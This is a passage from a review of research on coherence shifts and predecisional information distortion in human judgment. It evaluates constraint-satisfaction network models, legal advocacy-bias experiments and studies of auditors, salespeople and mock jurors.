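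Co3 is a looser variant of ECHO that ignores simplicity and allows a positive link between any two ideas that seem to belong together. Barbara Spellman and colleagues had used it to model changes of opinion during the 1991 Gulf War, when people who came to think worse of Saddam Hussein also tended to become less pacifist.

Holyoak and Simon used Co3 to simulate one imaginary student in their libel case. Before the case, the arguments had almost no links to one another and only faint outside support, with a slightly stronger opinion against regulating the internet. After 50 cycles, every activation lay between −.28 and .18. Holyoak and Simon then added the two verdicts, linked them to the arguments, and ran another 50 cycles. The verdict for Smith reached .92, and the network accepted all of Smith's arguments and strongly rejected all of Quest's. The opinion about regulation had pushed the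 network toward Smith. But Co3 chooses which nodes to update partly at random, so other runs ended with a verdict for Quest and the opposite view of every argument.

The students' average scores after the verdict stayed much closer to neutral than the simulation's. Holyoak and Simon presented the simulation as proof that constraint satisfaction *can* produce the pattern, and did not try to match the students' numbers.

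Glöckner and Betsch (2008) designed the PCS model to make more exact predictions about everyday choices. In their account, the network settles automatically, and people add slower, deliberate thinking when the result isn't coherent enough. The number of cycles before the network settles predicts how long a choice will take, and the final gap in activation between the options predicts how confident the person will be. The final activation of a cue, such as a weather forecast, predicts how reliable the person will now consider it.

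### Weather forecasts and city sizes

The last of these predictions conflicts with a popular theory of how people make simple choices. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people rely on "fast-and-frugal heuristics", or short rules that ignore most of the information. In the best known, take-the-best, people follow the most reliable cue that distinguishes the options. Someone choosing between two holiday destinations would believe the most trusted forecaster who predicted different weather for the two, and nothing in the rule would change how reliable that forecaster seemed.

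In *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008) tested the two theories against each other. They asked 74 students at the University of Erfurt to rate, from −100 to 100, how much they would rely on each of four sources for a weather forecast seven days ahead: the television channels SAT.1 and ZDF, the newspaper *Bild* and the website wetter.de. After half an hour of unrelated tasks, the students saw forecasts from all four sources for two destinations, chose the destination less likely to have rain, and rated the sources again.

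Three sources always favoured one destination and the fourth favoured the other. The dissenting source was ZDF for half the students and SAT.1 for the other half. In both groups, average trust fell in the dissenting source and rose in the other three, in each case by less than ten points. Nearly all the students followed the majority, including 21 of the 23 who had rated the dissenting source as the most reliable, so those 21 can't have been using take-the-best.

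Because the researchers randomly chose which source would dissent, this experiment avoids the sorting problem in the libel studies. However, it may be sensible to trust a forecaster less when three others disagree with it, so the result doesn't show that the students made a mistake.

In a second experiment, 65 students thought about the forecasts without choosing a destination. Trust in ZDF, the source that disagreed, fell again, and trust in the others rose. This suggests the shift doesn't depend on making a choice.

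The third experiment used the task of judging which of two cities is larger, which Gigerenzer's group had made famous. The students, 60 of whom were included in the analysis, first estimated how well each of four features predicts a city's size: being a state capital, or having a university, an international airport or a top-league football team. Later they imagined being on a quiz show. City A was a state capital but had none of the other three features, while City B had all three but was not a capital. The students rated the four features again while they waited for a further clue that never came, and then chose a city.

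The students' average estimate for state capitals fell from 76.5% to 70.9%, while the estimate for airports barely changed, from 75.2% to 74.1%, so airports became the most trusted cue. This is harder to defend as good reasoning than the loss of trust in a forecaster, because the cities were imaginary and the students never learned which was larger. They therefore had little reason to revise their view of how well capital status predicts size in general. Ratings of the three cues on the winning side did not rise substantially, so only half of the predicted pattern appeared. Neither this experiment nor the second had a comparison group that rated the cues twice without seeing the problem.

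### Free parameters and assumed links

A network with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any result. Glöckner and colleagues limited this risk by using the same settings for every student in all three experiments. They also found that their predictions still held when they changed the decay and how strongly the options competed. Together, these are good evidence against the objection that they tuned the model to the data.

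It is less clear how well the fixed model did. In the weather experiment with a choice, the correlations between the model's predictions and the students' later ratings ranged from .61 to .87 across the four sources. But the model starts from each student's earlier ratings. It turns a rating *v* into a link of weight (*v*/200)², so a source rated 74 gets a weight of about .14. With the published settings, that source would settle at about .73 on its own and about .71 if it opposed the winning destination. Most of the prediction therefore repeats the first rating, and people's second ratings usually resemble their first.

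A better test is whether the model improves predictions once the earlier rating is known. Glöckner and colleagues report that it does, but the improvement missed the usual 5% threshold for significance when they controlled only for the earlier rating. It met the threshold when they also controlled for the experimental group and for general differences between the sources. The model's predictions of choices are not much stronger evidence. They were right for 96% of the students in the weather task and 75% in the city task, while guessing that every student would side with the majority of the cues would have been right about 95% and 77% of the time.

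Marewski (2010), in *On the Theoretical Precision and Strategy Selection Problem of a Single-Strategy Approach*, argued that the PCS model was not fully specified, whereas Gigerenzer's heuristics were precise enough to yield numerical predictions. Glöckner and colleagues had objected that Gigerenzer's approach did not explain how people choose among their many heuristics. Marewski replied that researchers had made progress on that problem and that the PCS model only disguised it. The objection has some force, because a single rule for settling networks does not explain how a person decides what goes into the network.

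Glöckner and colleagues objected that a theory with an unlimited toolbox can explain any result by adding another tool. The same could be said of networks, since a modeller can always add another node. The two sides later worked on the problem together in *Some metatheoretical reflections on adaptive decision making and the strategy selection problem* (Marewski, Bröder and Glöckner, 2018).

A more recent experiment tests the rival theories more fairly. In Forst and Glöckner (2026), *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, 128 people each made 60 choices between two stocks. They saw four experts' predictions about the stocks and how often each expert had been right. Half were told to decide quickly and intuitively, the other half to take their time and reflect. The researchers then checked which model best explained each person's choices,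 decision times and confidence taken together.

The PCS model best fit the choices of 59% of participants. A rule that adds up the experts' predictions, weighting each by the expert's past accuracy, best fit another 28%, and simpler rules such as take-the-best fit the remaining 13%. These proportions did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions, although participants told to reflect took about nine seconds per choice, compared with six for the others.

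Choices alone would hardly have separated the models. The version of PCS fitted to each person matched 93% of choices, the weighted sum 89% and take-the-best 87%. The weighted sum fitted people's confidence very slightly better. Much of the difference between the models seems to have come from decision times. People chose faster when the experts' predictions pointed clearly to one stock, which PCS predicts but a rule that adds up the same number of predictions each time does not.

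The fitted version had two free parameters for each person. One controlled how much more a good expert counted than a mediocre one, and the other controlled how consistently the person chose the favoured stock. Many estimates of the first parameter fell at the ends of the planned range, so Forst and Glöckner widened it. Their conclusions were the same with either range. They also penalised models for extra parameters and tested the fitted model on choices not used to fit it, which addresses much of the concern about the model's flexibility.

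But nobody in this experiment rated the experts before and after choosing, so the results support the network as an account of choice without testing the coherence shift. Forst and Glöckner also did not fit evidence accumulation models to their data. In these models, a major rival to the network, a person gathers evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Forst and Glöckner argue, reasonably, that the models need extra assumptions to explain why people change their view of the evidence instead of merely adding it up.

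### Simon and Read's general framework

Simon and Read extend the idea to many well-known biases. In their framework, constraint satisfaction is an ordinary and mostly useful way of making sense of the world, and these biases arise when something inappropriate dominates the network. They call a cluster of nodes that draws the rest of the network towards it an "attractor". An existing belief can act as an attractor and produce confirmation bias. Knowledge of how events turned out can do the same and produce hindsight bias, in which people overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The framework also covers wishes and emotions as well as evidence.

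Simon and Read demonstrate this with a simulation of Lord and colleagues' death penalty experiment. Each side of the debate has nodes for the attitude to the death penalty, the belief about deterrence and the quality of the research. Nodes on the same side support one another and inhibit their opposites. When Simon and Read gave outside support to the attitude in favour of the death penalty, the node for "convincing" settled at .28 for the study that found a deterrent effect and at −.28 for the study that didn't. This matches the direction of the original results, but it is unsurprising because the links already joined each study to its side of the debate.

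Another simulation involves Debbie Miller, a student whom a university suspects of cheating in an exam. In the experiment it was based on, some participants learned that a drunk driver had killed her brother, which made them more sympathetic and more inclined to think she was innocent. The activations in the network correlated at .68 with the participants' average ratings, so the network accounted for a little under half of the variation in those averages.

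That network also settled with two contradictory conclusions accepted, "did not cheat" at .72 and "cheated" at .45. In the worked example above, the losing verdict fell to −.80. Both networks satisfy constraints, but they differ in how the modeller connected the nodes and how strong the links are. "Constraint satisfaction" alone therefore doesn't predict whether people will reject the losing side outright or just find it a bit less convincing.

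Simon and Read invite other researchers to fit the model to more data and test it against competing models, and suggest using it to make predictions from measured beliefs and links. Researchers could ask people how strongly they thought each pair of claims was connected, and build the network from the answers before anyone saw the case. The modeller could then no longer choose links that give the right result.

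## Dissonance, motivation or constraint satisfaction

In the network models, ratings shift because linked beliefs settle into agreement, even if nobody feels uncomfortable about a contradiction or wants one side to win. Real jurors often do have such discomfort or preferences, and either could lead them to doubt an alibi once they lean towards conviction. To tell these explanations apart, psychologists have looked at when ratings shift, whether people must commit to a decision first, and whether the shift persists when they have good reason to be accurate.

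### What each explanation predicts

Festinger called two beliefs dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other, as when a person stands in the rain but doesn't get wet. In his theory, a decision causes discomfort, and ratings then shift to relieve it. Several later versions added conditions, of which *The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015) mentions commitment to the decision, a threat to the person's self-image, and irreparable harm. A juror who is still weighing the evidence usually meets none of these conditions.

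Other versions of dissonance theory don't require a decision. Bertram Gawronski argued in 2012 that dissonance comes from contradictory beliefs. For example, someone who feels sure they are good at a subject may get a poor grade in it. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a recent introduction to the topic, likewise requires only that a person's relevant beliefs be inconsistent. On that definition a juror can feel dissonance before the verdict, so an early shift doesn't count against the theory. The theory still predicts that the juror feels discomfort and that the shift relieves it.

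Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a person's goals, deliberately or not. In 1990 Ziva Kunda distinguished directional goals, which favour a particular conclusion, from the goal of accuracy. If a lawyer discounts a witness only out of a desire to win, the discounting should fade once winning no longer matters and the lawyer has good reason to be accurate.

In 2008, J. Edward Russo and colleagues proposed a different motive for distorting information, an active goal of keeping it consistent. This goal doesn't favour either side, so it could explain shifts in people with no stake in the outcome. Engel and Glöckner cite a 2010 study by Glöckner and Ostermann that gives the idea some indirect support. In that study, people with a stronger preference for consistency showed larger coherence shifts.

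Constraint satisfaction predicts that paying people to be accurate won't easily change an interpretation they have already formed, because they read each piece of evidence in light of it.

| Explanation | When ratings shift | What triggers the shift | Effect of rewarding accuracy | When the person no longer has a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festinger's dissonance theory | After a decision | Discomfort caused by the decision | Unclear | Shift lasts while the person stands by the decision |
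| Looser dissonance theories | Before or after | Discomfort at a contradiction | Unclear | Unclear |
| Motivated reasoning | Before or after | A wish for one outcome | Smaller shift | Shift fades |
| Goal of consistency | Before or after | An active wish for consistency | Smaller shift, if accuracy displaces the goal | Shift lasts while the goal is active |
| Constraint satisfaction | Mostly before | Linked beliefs and a slight leaning | Little effect | Shift persists |

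Engel and Glöckner draw the contrast between motivated reasoning and constraint satisfaction in the last two columns. The other entries in those columns are extrapolations. Even the prediction that coherence shifts persist needs qualifying, because other experiments have found that they fade with time.

### Changed minds and assigned verdicts

The shifts in the libel case began before the verdict and also appeared in students who were only memorising the arguments, which is hard to reconcile with Festinger's original theory. Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, added several tests using a complex criminal case about an employee suspected of stealing from his company's safe. They varied the strength of the evidence, which changed how many participants convicted but not the pattern of the shifts. Participants with different prior attitudes also shifted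 in similar ways, so it seems unlikely that they were just reading the evidence to protect those attitudes.

Some participants changed their preferred verdict partway through, and their ratings of the facts changed to match. This is only limited evidence against the idea that a first preference commits people to defending it, because anyone who kept defending theirs wouldn't be in this group. It is also unclear whether the new preference changed the ratings or the other way around.

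Assigning people to a verdict avoids the second problem. When Simon, Snow and Read did this, the assignment strongly affected how participants evaluated the evidence. According to Engel and Glöckner, participants played a law student working for a retired judge who arbitrated labour disputes. The judge had already decided the case, though participants didn't know which way, and they expected to help draft the opinion. Participants' own verdicts leaned towards the side the researchers had assigned.

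People assigned to a side can still have a reason to want it to be right, so a cleaner test has to remove that reason.

### Paying former advocates to be accurate

Engel and Glöckner tried this with a German version of the theft case. A construction company accuses its employee Hans H. of stealing €5,200 from a safe that someone opened at 7:14 one evening. A technician is "at least 95%" certain that he saw Hans hurrying out of the office, and the next day Hans repaid a loan of €4,870. But a manager saw Hans across town at 8:00, and the drive takes 45 to 50 minutes.

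Participants first rated similar evidence in unrelated stories. Then they played an intern for the prosecution or the defence, read the case, and spent 20 minutes sketching a plea. Engel and Glöckner then asked them to predict how real judges had ruled. Three of the four judges they had consulted at the regional court in Oldenburg would have convicted. In the first two experiments, participants had finished acting for their side before they made the prediction, and they could earn money only by getting it right. In the third, they still had a client, but they were told that an accurate prediction would help that client in a plea bargain.

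| Experiment | Participants | Reason to be accurate | Prosecution side predicting conviction | Defence side predicting conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | €5 for a correct prediction | 64% | 50% |
| 2 | 92 | €100 for a correct prediction, paid in one case out of ten | 56% | 40% |
| 3 | 29 | A better plea bargain | 46% | 37% |

The bias persisted, but the statistical evidence for it is modest. Engel and Glöckner used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of the effect. The 14-point difference in the first experiment was significant (p = .039), and the 16-point difference in the second just missed significance (p = .07). Neither would have been significant in the more usual two-sided test, though two similar results are more convincing together than either is alone.

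The second reward was also smaller than it sounds, because a one-in-ten chance of payment made a correct prediction worth €10 on average, twice as much as in the first experiment. Participants did seem to take the question more seriously, spending about 40 seconds on it rather than 21 to 28.

Almost all of the shift came from discounting the other side's evidence. In the first experiment, which used a scale from −500 to 500, the prosecution side lowered its average rating of the evidence for innocence by 125 points and raised its rating of the evidence for guilt by only 10. The defence side lowered its rating of the evidence for guilt by 55 points and barely changed its rating of the rest.

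Participants could look up the evidence again while writing, but which items they chose didn't explain the effect of their role on their predictions. Once changes in their ratings were taken into account, role no longer had a significant effect. Engel and Glöckner conclude that coherence shifts caused the bias. However, participants gave their second ratings after making the prediction, so they may have adjusted the ratings to fit it.

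The argument against motivated reasoning also has a gap. The results suggest that people don't need a *current* motive to make a biased prediction. But participants had a motive while writing the plea, and it may have changed what they believed. Someone who has spent 20 minutes persuading themselves that the alibi is weak will honestly report that it is weak when offered €5 for the truth. Constraint satisfaction explains why such a belief might last, but it might also last because people remember their own arguments well.

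Read and colleagues asked 183 internet volunteers to read about a couple, Jenny and Mark, and decide whether to buy Jenny a $50 necklace as an engagement gift, which made sense only if the couple would stay together. To give some volunteers a reason to think carefully from the beginning, the researchers first told them that the task would reveal their social intelligence. The researchers expected this to increase the shift, but it made no difference. Perhaps the volunteers didn't care how a website rated their social intelligence.

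One result suggests that people can escape the bias. Among the slower half of participants in Engel and Glöckner's first experiment, the two sides' predictions did not differ significantly. The second experiment showed a similar but weaker tendency. Thinking for longer may have corrected the bias, or people who saw both sides may have found it harder to decide. Engel and Glöckner measured how long participants took but didn't control it, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

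In the third experiment, participants also made a plea bargain offer. Prosecutors named the lowest fine they would accept and defenders named the highest, measured in days of the defendant's income. If the offers overlapped, the fine would be the midpoint between them. On average, prosecutors asked for 70 days and defenders offered 18.

The gap in offers may reflect bargaining tactics as well as bias. Engel and Glöckner argue that neither side had any interest in exaggerating, because that makes a deal less likely, but the midpoint rule also rewards exaggeration. If the defender will go up to 80 days, a prosecutor who asks for 40 gets 60, and one who asks for 70 gets 75. With only 29 participants, the nine-point gap in predictions could easily be chance.

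Law students show the same bias in class. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned them a side in a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions of the outcome substantially favoured that side. A reminder that prediction calls for a more neutral view than advocacy had no effect.

Motives may still matter, because taking a side seems to create them. Engel and Glöckner describe unpublished experiments in which Simon, Stenstrom and Read asked participants to investigate a case of alleged cheating for either the university or the student. Although told to be fair and objective, participants came to wish that their own side would win. In a later experiment, those who wished this more strongly were also more biased. The data fitted well with a statistical model in which partisanship affected judgments of guilt through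 both motivation and coherence shifts.

Newer work also treats wanting to win as part of the effect. In *The Adversarial Mindset*, Simon, Ahn and colleagues (2020) argue that competition, despite its real benefits, also puts competitors into a particular frame of mind. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology behind adversarial legal procedure, describes a broad bias in people who play an adversarial role. The bias affects how they read the evidence, what they believe and how they judge the case, and it brings corresponding motives with it. If the role partly produces these motives, a finding that biased people want to win doesn't show that this desire caused their bias.

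### Sympathy, anger and the facts

Simon, Stenstrom and Read's 2015 experiments tested whether people's feelings change along with their reading of the evidence. The first used Jenny and Mark again, but participants only judged how committed Jenny was and made no decision. Among the 178 people in the analysis, those who judged her uncommitted had shifted towards less charitable readings of her behaviour. They also liked her less, felt angrier with her and had more sympathy for Mark. Since participants had no decision to justify, these results are further evidence against the original dissonance theory. They don't show whether the feelings or the readings came first.

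In the other three experiments, Simon and colleagues changed one element of a case at random and watched what else changed:

| What differed between groups | Result | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| An eyewitness to a murder suspect's flight was "absolutely certain" or "not certain at all" | 61% or 35% convicted | With a certain witness, people read the other evidence as more incriminating, liked the suspect less and felt angrier with him |
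| A drunk driver had killed the brother of Debbie Miller, the student suspected of cheating, or the case didn't mention a brother | 30% or 48% decided she had cheated | With the death, people read the evidence more favourably and liked her more |
| The university had been ignoring honest students' interests, had been too harsh, or the information was mixed | 59%, 39% or 43% decided Debbie had cheated | In the first group, people read the evidence less favourably and felt angrier with her |

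Kunda's motivated reasoning predicts that sympathy for Debbie would affect the verdict, but not the reverse effect in the murder case, where stronger evidence changed people's feelings. Simon and colleagues take the effects in both directions as support for constraint satisfaction, though no special theory is needed to explain why people get angrier with a man when they think he is more likely to be a murderer. The more distinctive result is that one witness's certainty changed how people read unrelated evidence, such as whether the suspect could have driven across town in time.

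Debbie's case is a better test of whether feelings can affect how people read the facts. Her brother's death has no obvious bearing on whether she was crouching over her papers because of a bad back, or whether the supervisor was too eager to catch someone on her first day. Yet people who knew of the death read such details more in Debbie's favour.

However, Simon and colleagues excluded 47 people who had read about the death, nearly all because they said that a tragedy makes a student more likely to cheat. Of those excluded, 62% decided that Debbie had cheated. Including them raises the share of people who read about the death and decided she had cheated from 30% to about 36%, compared with 48% of those who were not told about a brother. The effect is smaller but remains, although the shift on the facts pointing to guilt is no longer significant.

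The final experiment was meant to change only what people wanted. The first group read that cheats had been benefiting at the expense of honest students and damaging the university's reputation, while the second read that an overzealous university had hurt innocent students. Simon and colleagues regard this information as unrelated to what Debbie did. But an accused student is more likely to be guilty if cheating is common, and less likely if false accusations are common. Part of the difference in verdicts could therefore come from ordinary reasoning about these background facts.

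### Whether ratings reveal the decision

In all these experiments, researchers infer how people decide from how they rate the evidence. Engel and Rahal questioned that inference with the oil-tank case. They had expected students' gaze to follow the same drift as their ratings. Gaze and ratings both seemed to predict the decision, but they were essentially uncorrelated with each other.

If a rating changed as a result of the process of deciding, the change should be related to what the person was attending to at the time. Engel and Rahal's explanation is that people must look at the arguments against a decision to reach it, and play those arguments down only when they present it, as a judge does in written reasons meant to persuade.

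That explanation depends on gaze being a good guide to the decision, and the evidence for that is weak. In the second of Engel and Rahal's two studies, their models predicted whether a student would ask for or award full compensation, with about 75% accuracy from gaze and 77% from ratings. But the models' inputs also included whether the student was playing a lawyer or a judge. By the paper's counts, guessing that every lawyer asked for full compensation and every judge awarded less would also have been right about three quarters of the time.

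Without the roles, accuracy in predicting the decision fell to 69% using ratings, 62% using how often students looked at each argument, and 59% using how long they looked. Always guessing "less than full" would have been right about 55% of the time. Gaze was therefore a weak predictor of the decision, so it isn't surprising that it was also a weak predictor of the ratings.

In their first study, with usable recordings from 116 students, gaze appeared to do much better. The models accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the sums students awarded or requested. But these models also included the student's role or the version of the case, both of which had large effects. They left out the usual constant term too, and omitting it tends to inflate the percentage of variation explained.

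Engel and Rahal also used the roles to compare motivated reasoning with dissonance. They reasoned that if people shift because they want a client to win, only the lawyers should shift. Dissonance should also affect judges, because any ruling disappoints someone with a reasonable claim, and judges can feel better about their ruling by re-evaluating the arguments. The lawyers shifted most consistently, but the 14 judges who awarded full compensation also came to give more weight to the owner's need for compensation and less to the driver's wish to save the cat. This suggests that wanting to win is not the only cause, though the group was small and these judges had chosen their own ruling.

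Engel and Rahal still favour constraint satisfaction. They suggest that it produces the decision and its later presentation independently, and that people look at opposing arguments because they need to dismiss them. This is possible, but they proposed it after failing to find the expected link between gaze and ratings. If the theory is compatible with people looking mostly at the winning side, mostly at the losing side or at both equally, it makes no prediction about gaze.

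The question of whether the shift helps to produce a decision or only makes it look justified also came up in an exchange about rationalization. In 2020 the psychologist Fiery Cushman argued that rationalization is useful. People often act from habit, instinct or social norms, and then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action reasonable. By adopting these, they can learn from whatever was sensible in the habit, instinct or norm. Cushman sees this as the reverse of rational choice, in which beliefs and desires lead to action.

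Simon and Holyoak (2020), in *Ex ante coherence shifts*, replied that the psychological processes can't be separated so clearly. They argued that people distort the features of their options before they act, until one option looks clearly better and choosing it seems rational, and that this distortion drives the choice.

In the libel case, people's ratings shifted before they reached a verdict, as we would expect if the shift drives the verdict. But a growing leaning toward one side could produce both the new ratings and the verdict, in which case the verdict would have been the same without the shift. To show that the shift drives the verdict, researchers would have to block it and see whether people then choose differently.

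### Rival theories inside one network

Constraint satisfaction is hard to distinguish from dissonance because a constraint network can reproduce dissonance effects. Shultz and Lepper (1996), in *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction*, simulated results from the two main kinds of dissonance experiment, in which people either act against their attitudes for little reward or choose between options. In several cases the network fitted the results better than dissonance theory did, and it correctly predicted the outcome of a new experiment in which people chose between undesirable options.

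Read, who helped develop the coherence account, similarly writes on his USC Dornsife page that constraint satisfaction provides a computational implementation of both dissonance and motivated cognition. A wish for one outcome can be another node in the network, as it was in the simulations of Debbie's case. Motivated reasoning explains the source of the wish, whose influence then spreads through the network to the evidence.

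The explanations therefore conflict on fewer points than their names suggest. Shifts that occur early, before any commitment, count against Festinger's original theory but not against the looser ones. Shifts also occur in people with no stake in the outcome, so wanting a particular outcome isn't necessary, though it can make the shift larger. The finding that bias persists when people are paid for accuracy is weaker evidence for choosing between the explanations, because a motive may have changed people's beliefs before anyone offered them money.

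The two explanations that are hardest to separate are a network that settles by itself and a person who actively wants consistency. Both predict early shifts towards whichever side is ahead. Researchers could try to strengthen the wish for consistency with an instruction, without changing the evidence. A larger shift would favour Russo's proposal, but a modeller could reproduce that result by strengthening the network's links. To rule this out, researchers would need to specify in advance how the instruction should change the network, or measure the wish for consistency separately from the shift.

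## Distortion of new information in consumer, managerial, auditing and medical choices

Russo, who proposed that people actively want consistency, has studied a similar bias since the 1990s, at first in everyday choices such as which restaurant to pick. He and his colleagues had people rate each new piece of information as it arrived, before they made their choice, whereas Holyoak and Simon compared ratings from before and after a case. Russo and his colleagues were looking for information distortion, which occurs when people rate new information as more favourable to the option they are leaning towards than people without that leaning do.

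The method suits almost any choice between two options, so researchers have used it to study auditors, salespeople, prospective jurors and family doctors as well as students.

### Rating one attribute at a time

Researchers call the method "stepwise evolution of preference". *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) describes its usual form. Participants choose between two options, say two restaurants, and read about one attribute at a time, such as the menus or the opening hours. After each attribute, they rate how far that information alone favours one restaurant or the other. They then say which restaurant is ahead overall, and often how confident they are that they will end up choosing it. Some researchers ask participants to imagine a horse race between the options, to make clear that the lead is provisional.

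A control group rates the same information but cannot form a leaning, because the researchers scramble the items and attach each one to a new pair of options. For example, in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (Miller, DeKay and colleagues, 2013), an item about urns S1 and S2 might follow one about urns K1 and K2.

For every item after the first, the score is

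distortion = s × (participant's rating − control group's average rating)

Here s is +1 if high ratings favour the option that was leading just before the item, and −1 if low ratings do. A positive score means the participant rated the item as more favourable to the leading option than the control group did.

Suppose a diner uses a scale from 1 (strongly favours restaurant A) to 9 (strongly favours restaurant B). With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

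| Item | Leader before the item | Control average | Diner's rating | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | None | 4.0 | 3 | – |
| Service | A | 5.2 | 4 | +1.2 |
| Hygiene report | A | 8.0 | 7 | +1.0 |
| Parking | B | 4.8 | 6 | +1.2 |

The diner's average distortion is 1.13 points. The hygiene report counts as distorted towards A because the diner found it less damning than the control group did. The diner still agrees that the report favours B, and the report puts B in the lead.

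Since the diner named the leader before seeing the new item, the rating of that item can't have caused that preference. But personal taste can still look like distortion. A diner who hates noise may put A ahead because it is small, and then rate A's lack of live music more favorably than the control group does. To avoid this, researchers can randomly vary the order of the information, so that chance decides which option gets the early lead, or collect the control ratings from the same people on another day.

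### Distortion before any commitment

In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) created a preference for one option in advance. They also tested people who had no initial preference and developed one along the way. In both situations, people distorted new information towards the option they preferred. This distortion was larger than the distortion that follows a decision, which psychologists usually attribute to dissonance.

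*Predecisional distortion of product information* (Russo, Meloy and Medvec, 1998) reports two experiments on made-up brands. People distorted new information in favour of whichever brand was leading, even if they didn't have to choose one. This distortion was roughly twice as large as the distortion that follows a decision. It was still substantial when the information clearly favoured one brand. When such information put the other brand ahead, people began to distort in favour of the new leader.

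These results count against Festinger's claim that people weigh their options impartially until they decide. They also make it unlikely that people are simply defending their first impression, since people stop favouring a brand once it falls behind. The results fit equally well with Russo's explanation, that people have a goal of consistency, and with the explanation that a network settles by itself.

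People who rate information in a biased way don't necessarily look for it in a biased way. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013) let people choose which user reviews to read about products such as a camera and a resort hotel. In three studies, people showed no tendency before their choice of product to seek out reviews that supported their leaning, and they reported aiming for a balance of positive and negative ones. After choosing, they did look for support. Their evaluation of what they read was biased both before and after the choice. Perhaps people know that one-sided reading leads to bad decisions and guard against it, but don't notice when they rate a review too generously. Other researchers have found biased search before a choice, but some of them had asked participants for a "preliminary decision", which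 may already feel like a real one.

Distortion also occurs when there is only one option. Several theories of choice hold that people exaggerate the differences between options to make choosing easier, which would make little sense with nothing to compare. In *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) asked 118 students to imagine spending a $150 gift on a personal digital assistant, a pocket computer of the time. Half read about its useful functions first and its $199 price fifth, and the other half read these two descriptions in the reverse order. Both groups read the same four neutral descriptions in between and at the end.

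Students who began with the functions rated the neutral descriptions an average of 6.06 on a nine-point scale of appeal, compared with 4.86 for those who began with the price. They also minded the price less, rating it 5.02, compared with 4.06 in the price-first group. Of the students who saw the functions first, 48% would have bought the device, compared with 22% of the others. The researchers assigned the order at random, so differences in taste can't explain these results.

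A second experiment by Bond and colleagues, in which 54 students judged scholarship candidates one at a time, is less convincing. Students who liked a candidate after the first piece of information rated the rest of the file higher, by 1.32 points if they had to award or deny the scholarship and by 1.84 points if they only had to grade the candidate. But the students formed their own first impressions, and the researchers measured distortion from the middle of the scale rather than from a control group's ratings. This method would count some of a generous marker's consistently high ratings as distortion.

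### Favouring the leader and disfavouring the trailer

A scale that runs from "favours A" to "favours B" can't show whether people are overrating the leading option or underrating its rival. Researchers therefore began to ask for a separate rating of each option. They call overrating the leader "proleader" distortion and underrating the other options "antitrailer" distortion.

Blanchard, Carlson and Meloy (2014), in *Biased Predecisional Processing of Leading and Nonleading Alternatives*, found that people both overrate the leading option and underrate trailing ones. According to DeKay's (2015) review of the field, *Predecisional Information Distortion*, the two forms were about equally strong in choices between two dry cleaners, backpacks or apartments. When people chose among six restaurants, they overrated the leader, rated the runner-up fairly and underrated the others more the lower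 they ranked. Underrating the sixth-placed restaurant does little to help find the best one, so the pattern fits better with a network in which every option has to be consistent with its evidence. However, participants had to rank all six restaurants after every attribute, and they might otherwise have ignored the low-ranked ones.

DeKay and colleagues found that people distorted even information that gave no reason to prefer either option. When two apartments both had "tasteful, newly renovated interiors", participants still saw this as favouring the one they were leaning towards.

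### Auditors, salespeople and prospective jurors

Auditors should be a hard test of whether professionals distort new information, because a biased audit can lead to legal action against them. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000), in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, compared them with salespeople, who they thought might distort more because their success depends on conviction. The participants were 90 employees of the accounting firm KPMG at a training session and 76 sales representatives of a drug company at a quarterly meeting, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions*, 2000).

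Each person made three choices. The auditors decided which of two client companies to put first, and the salespeople decided which of two physicians to visit on a short trip. Both groups also picked a restaurant for a business dinner and a dry cleaner for themselves. Auditors distorted new information significantly less than salespeople, but both groups distorted it substantially, and only slightly less in the professional choice than in the others. The participants seemed unaware of the distortion. Telling them that they would have to account for their decisions reduced it slightly among the salespeople and not at all among the auditors.

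An auditor's leaning can also come from the partner in charge. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. He was studying the growing practice of reviewing audits while they are under way, which lets junior staff learn the partner's opinion sooner. Wilks concluded that learning it sooner leads them to distort the evidence toward that opinion. Agreement between the junior and the partner is then a weaker check, because the junior did not reach the same view independently.

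The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes experiments in which Kurt Carlson and Russo tried the stepwise method on mock jurors. The students first watched a 20-minute video, made for real jurors in Wisconsin, that warned them against "hasty opinions or conclusions". Then 126 of them read a civil case and 122 read a criminal case. As they read the background and the witnesses' statements, they noted which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were in it. Carlson and Russo repeated the procedure with 148 people from the jury pool of a Wisconsin courthouse.

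Some distortion appeared in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors. If "some distortion" means an average score above zero, about half of an unbiased group would show it by chance. The size of the effect is more informative, and the prospective jurors distorted new information about twice as much as the students. Carlson and Russo suggest that the jurors, who were older, arrived with firmer beliefs and so became confident in one side sooner. In both groups, distortion rose with confidence in the leading verdict.

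News coverage can make jurors lean towards a verdict before the trial starts. Hope, Memon and McGeorge (2004), in *Understanding pretrial publicity*, exposed some of 116 students to damaging publicity about a case. Those students convicted more often than the others and distorted the testimony more in favour of the prosecution. This distortion statistically accounted for the effect of the publicity on the verdicts.

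### Physicians' diagnoses

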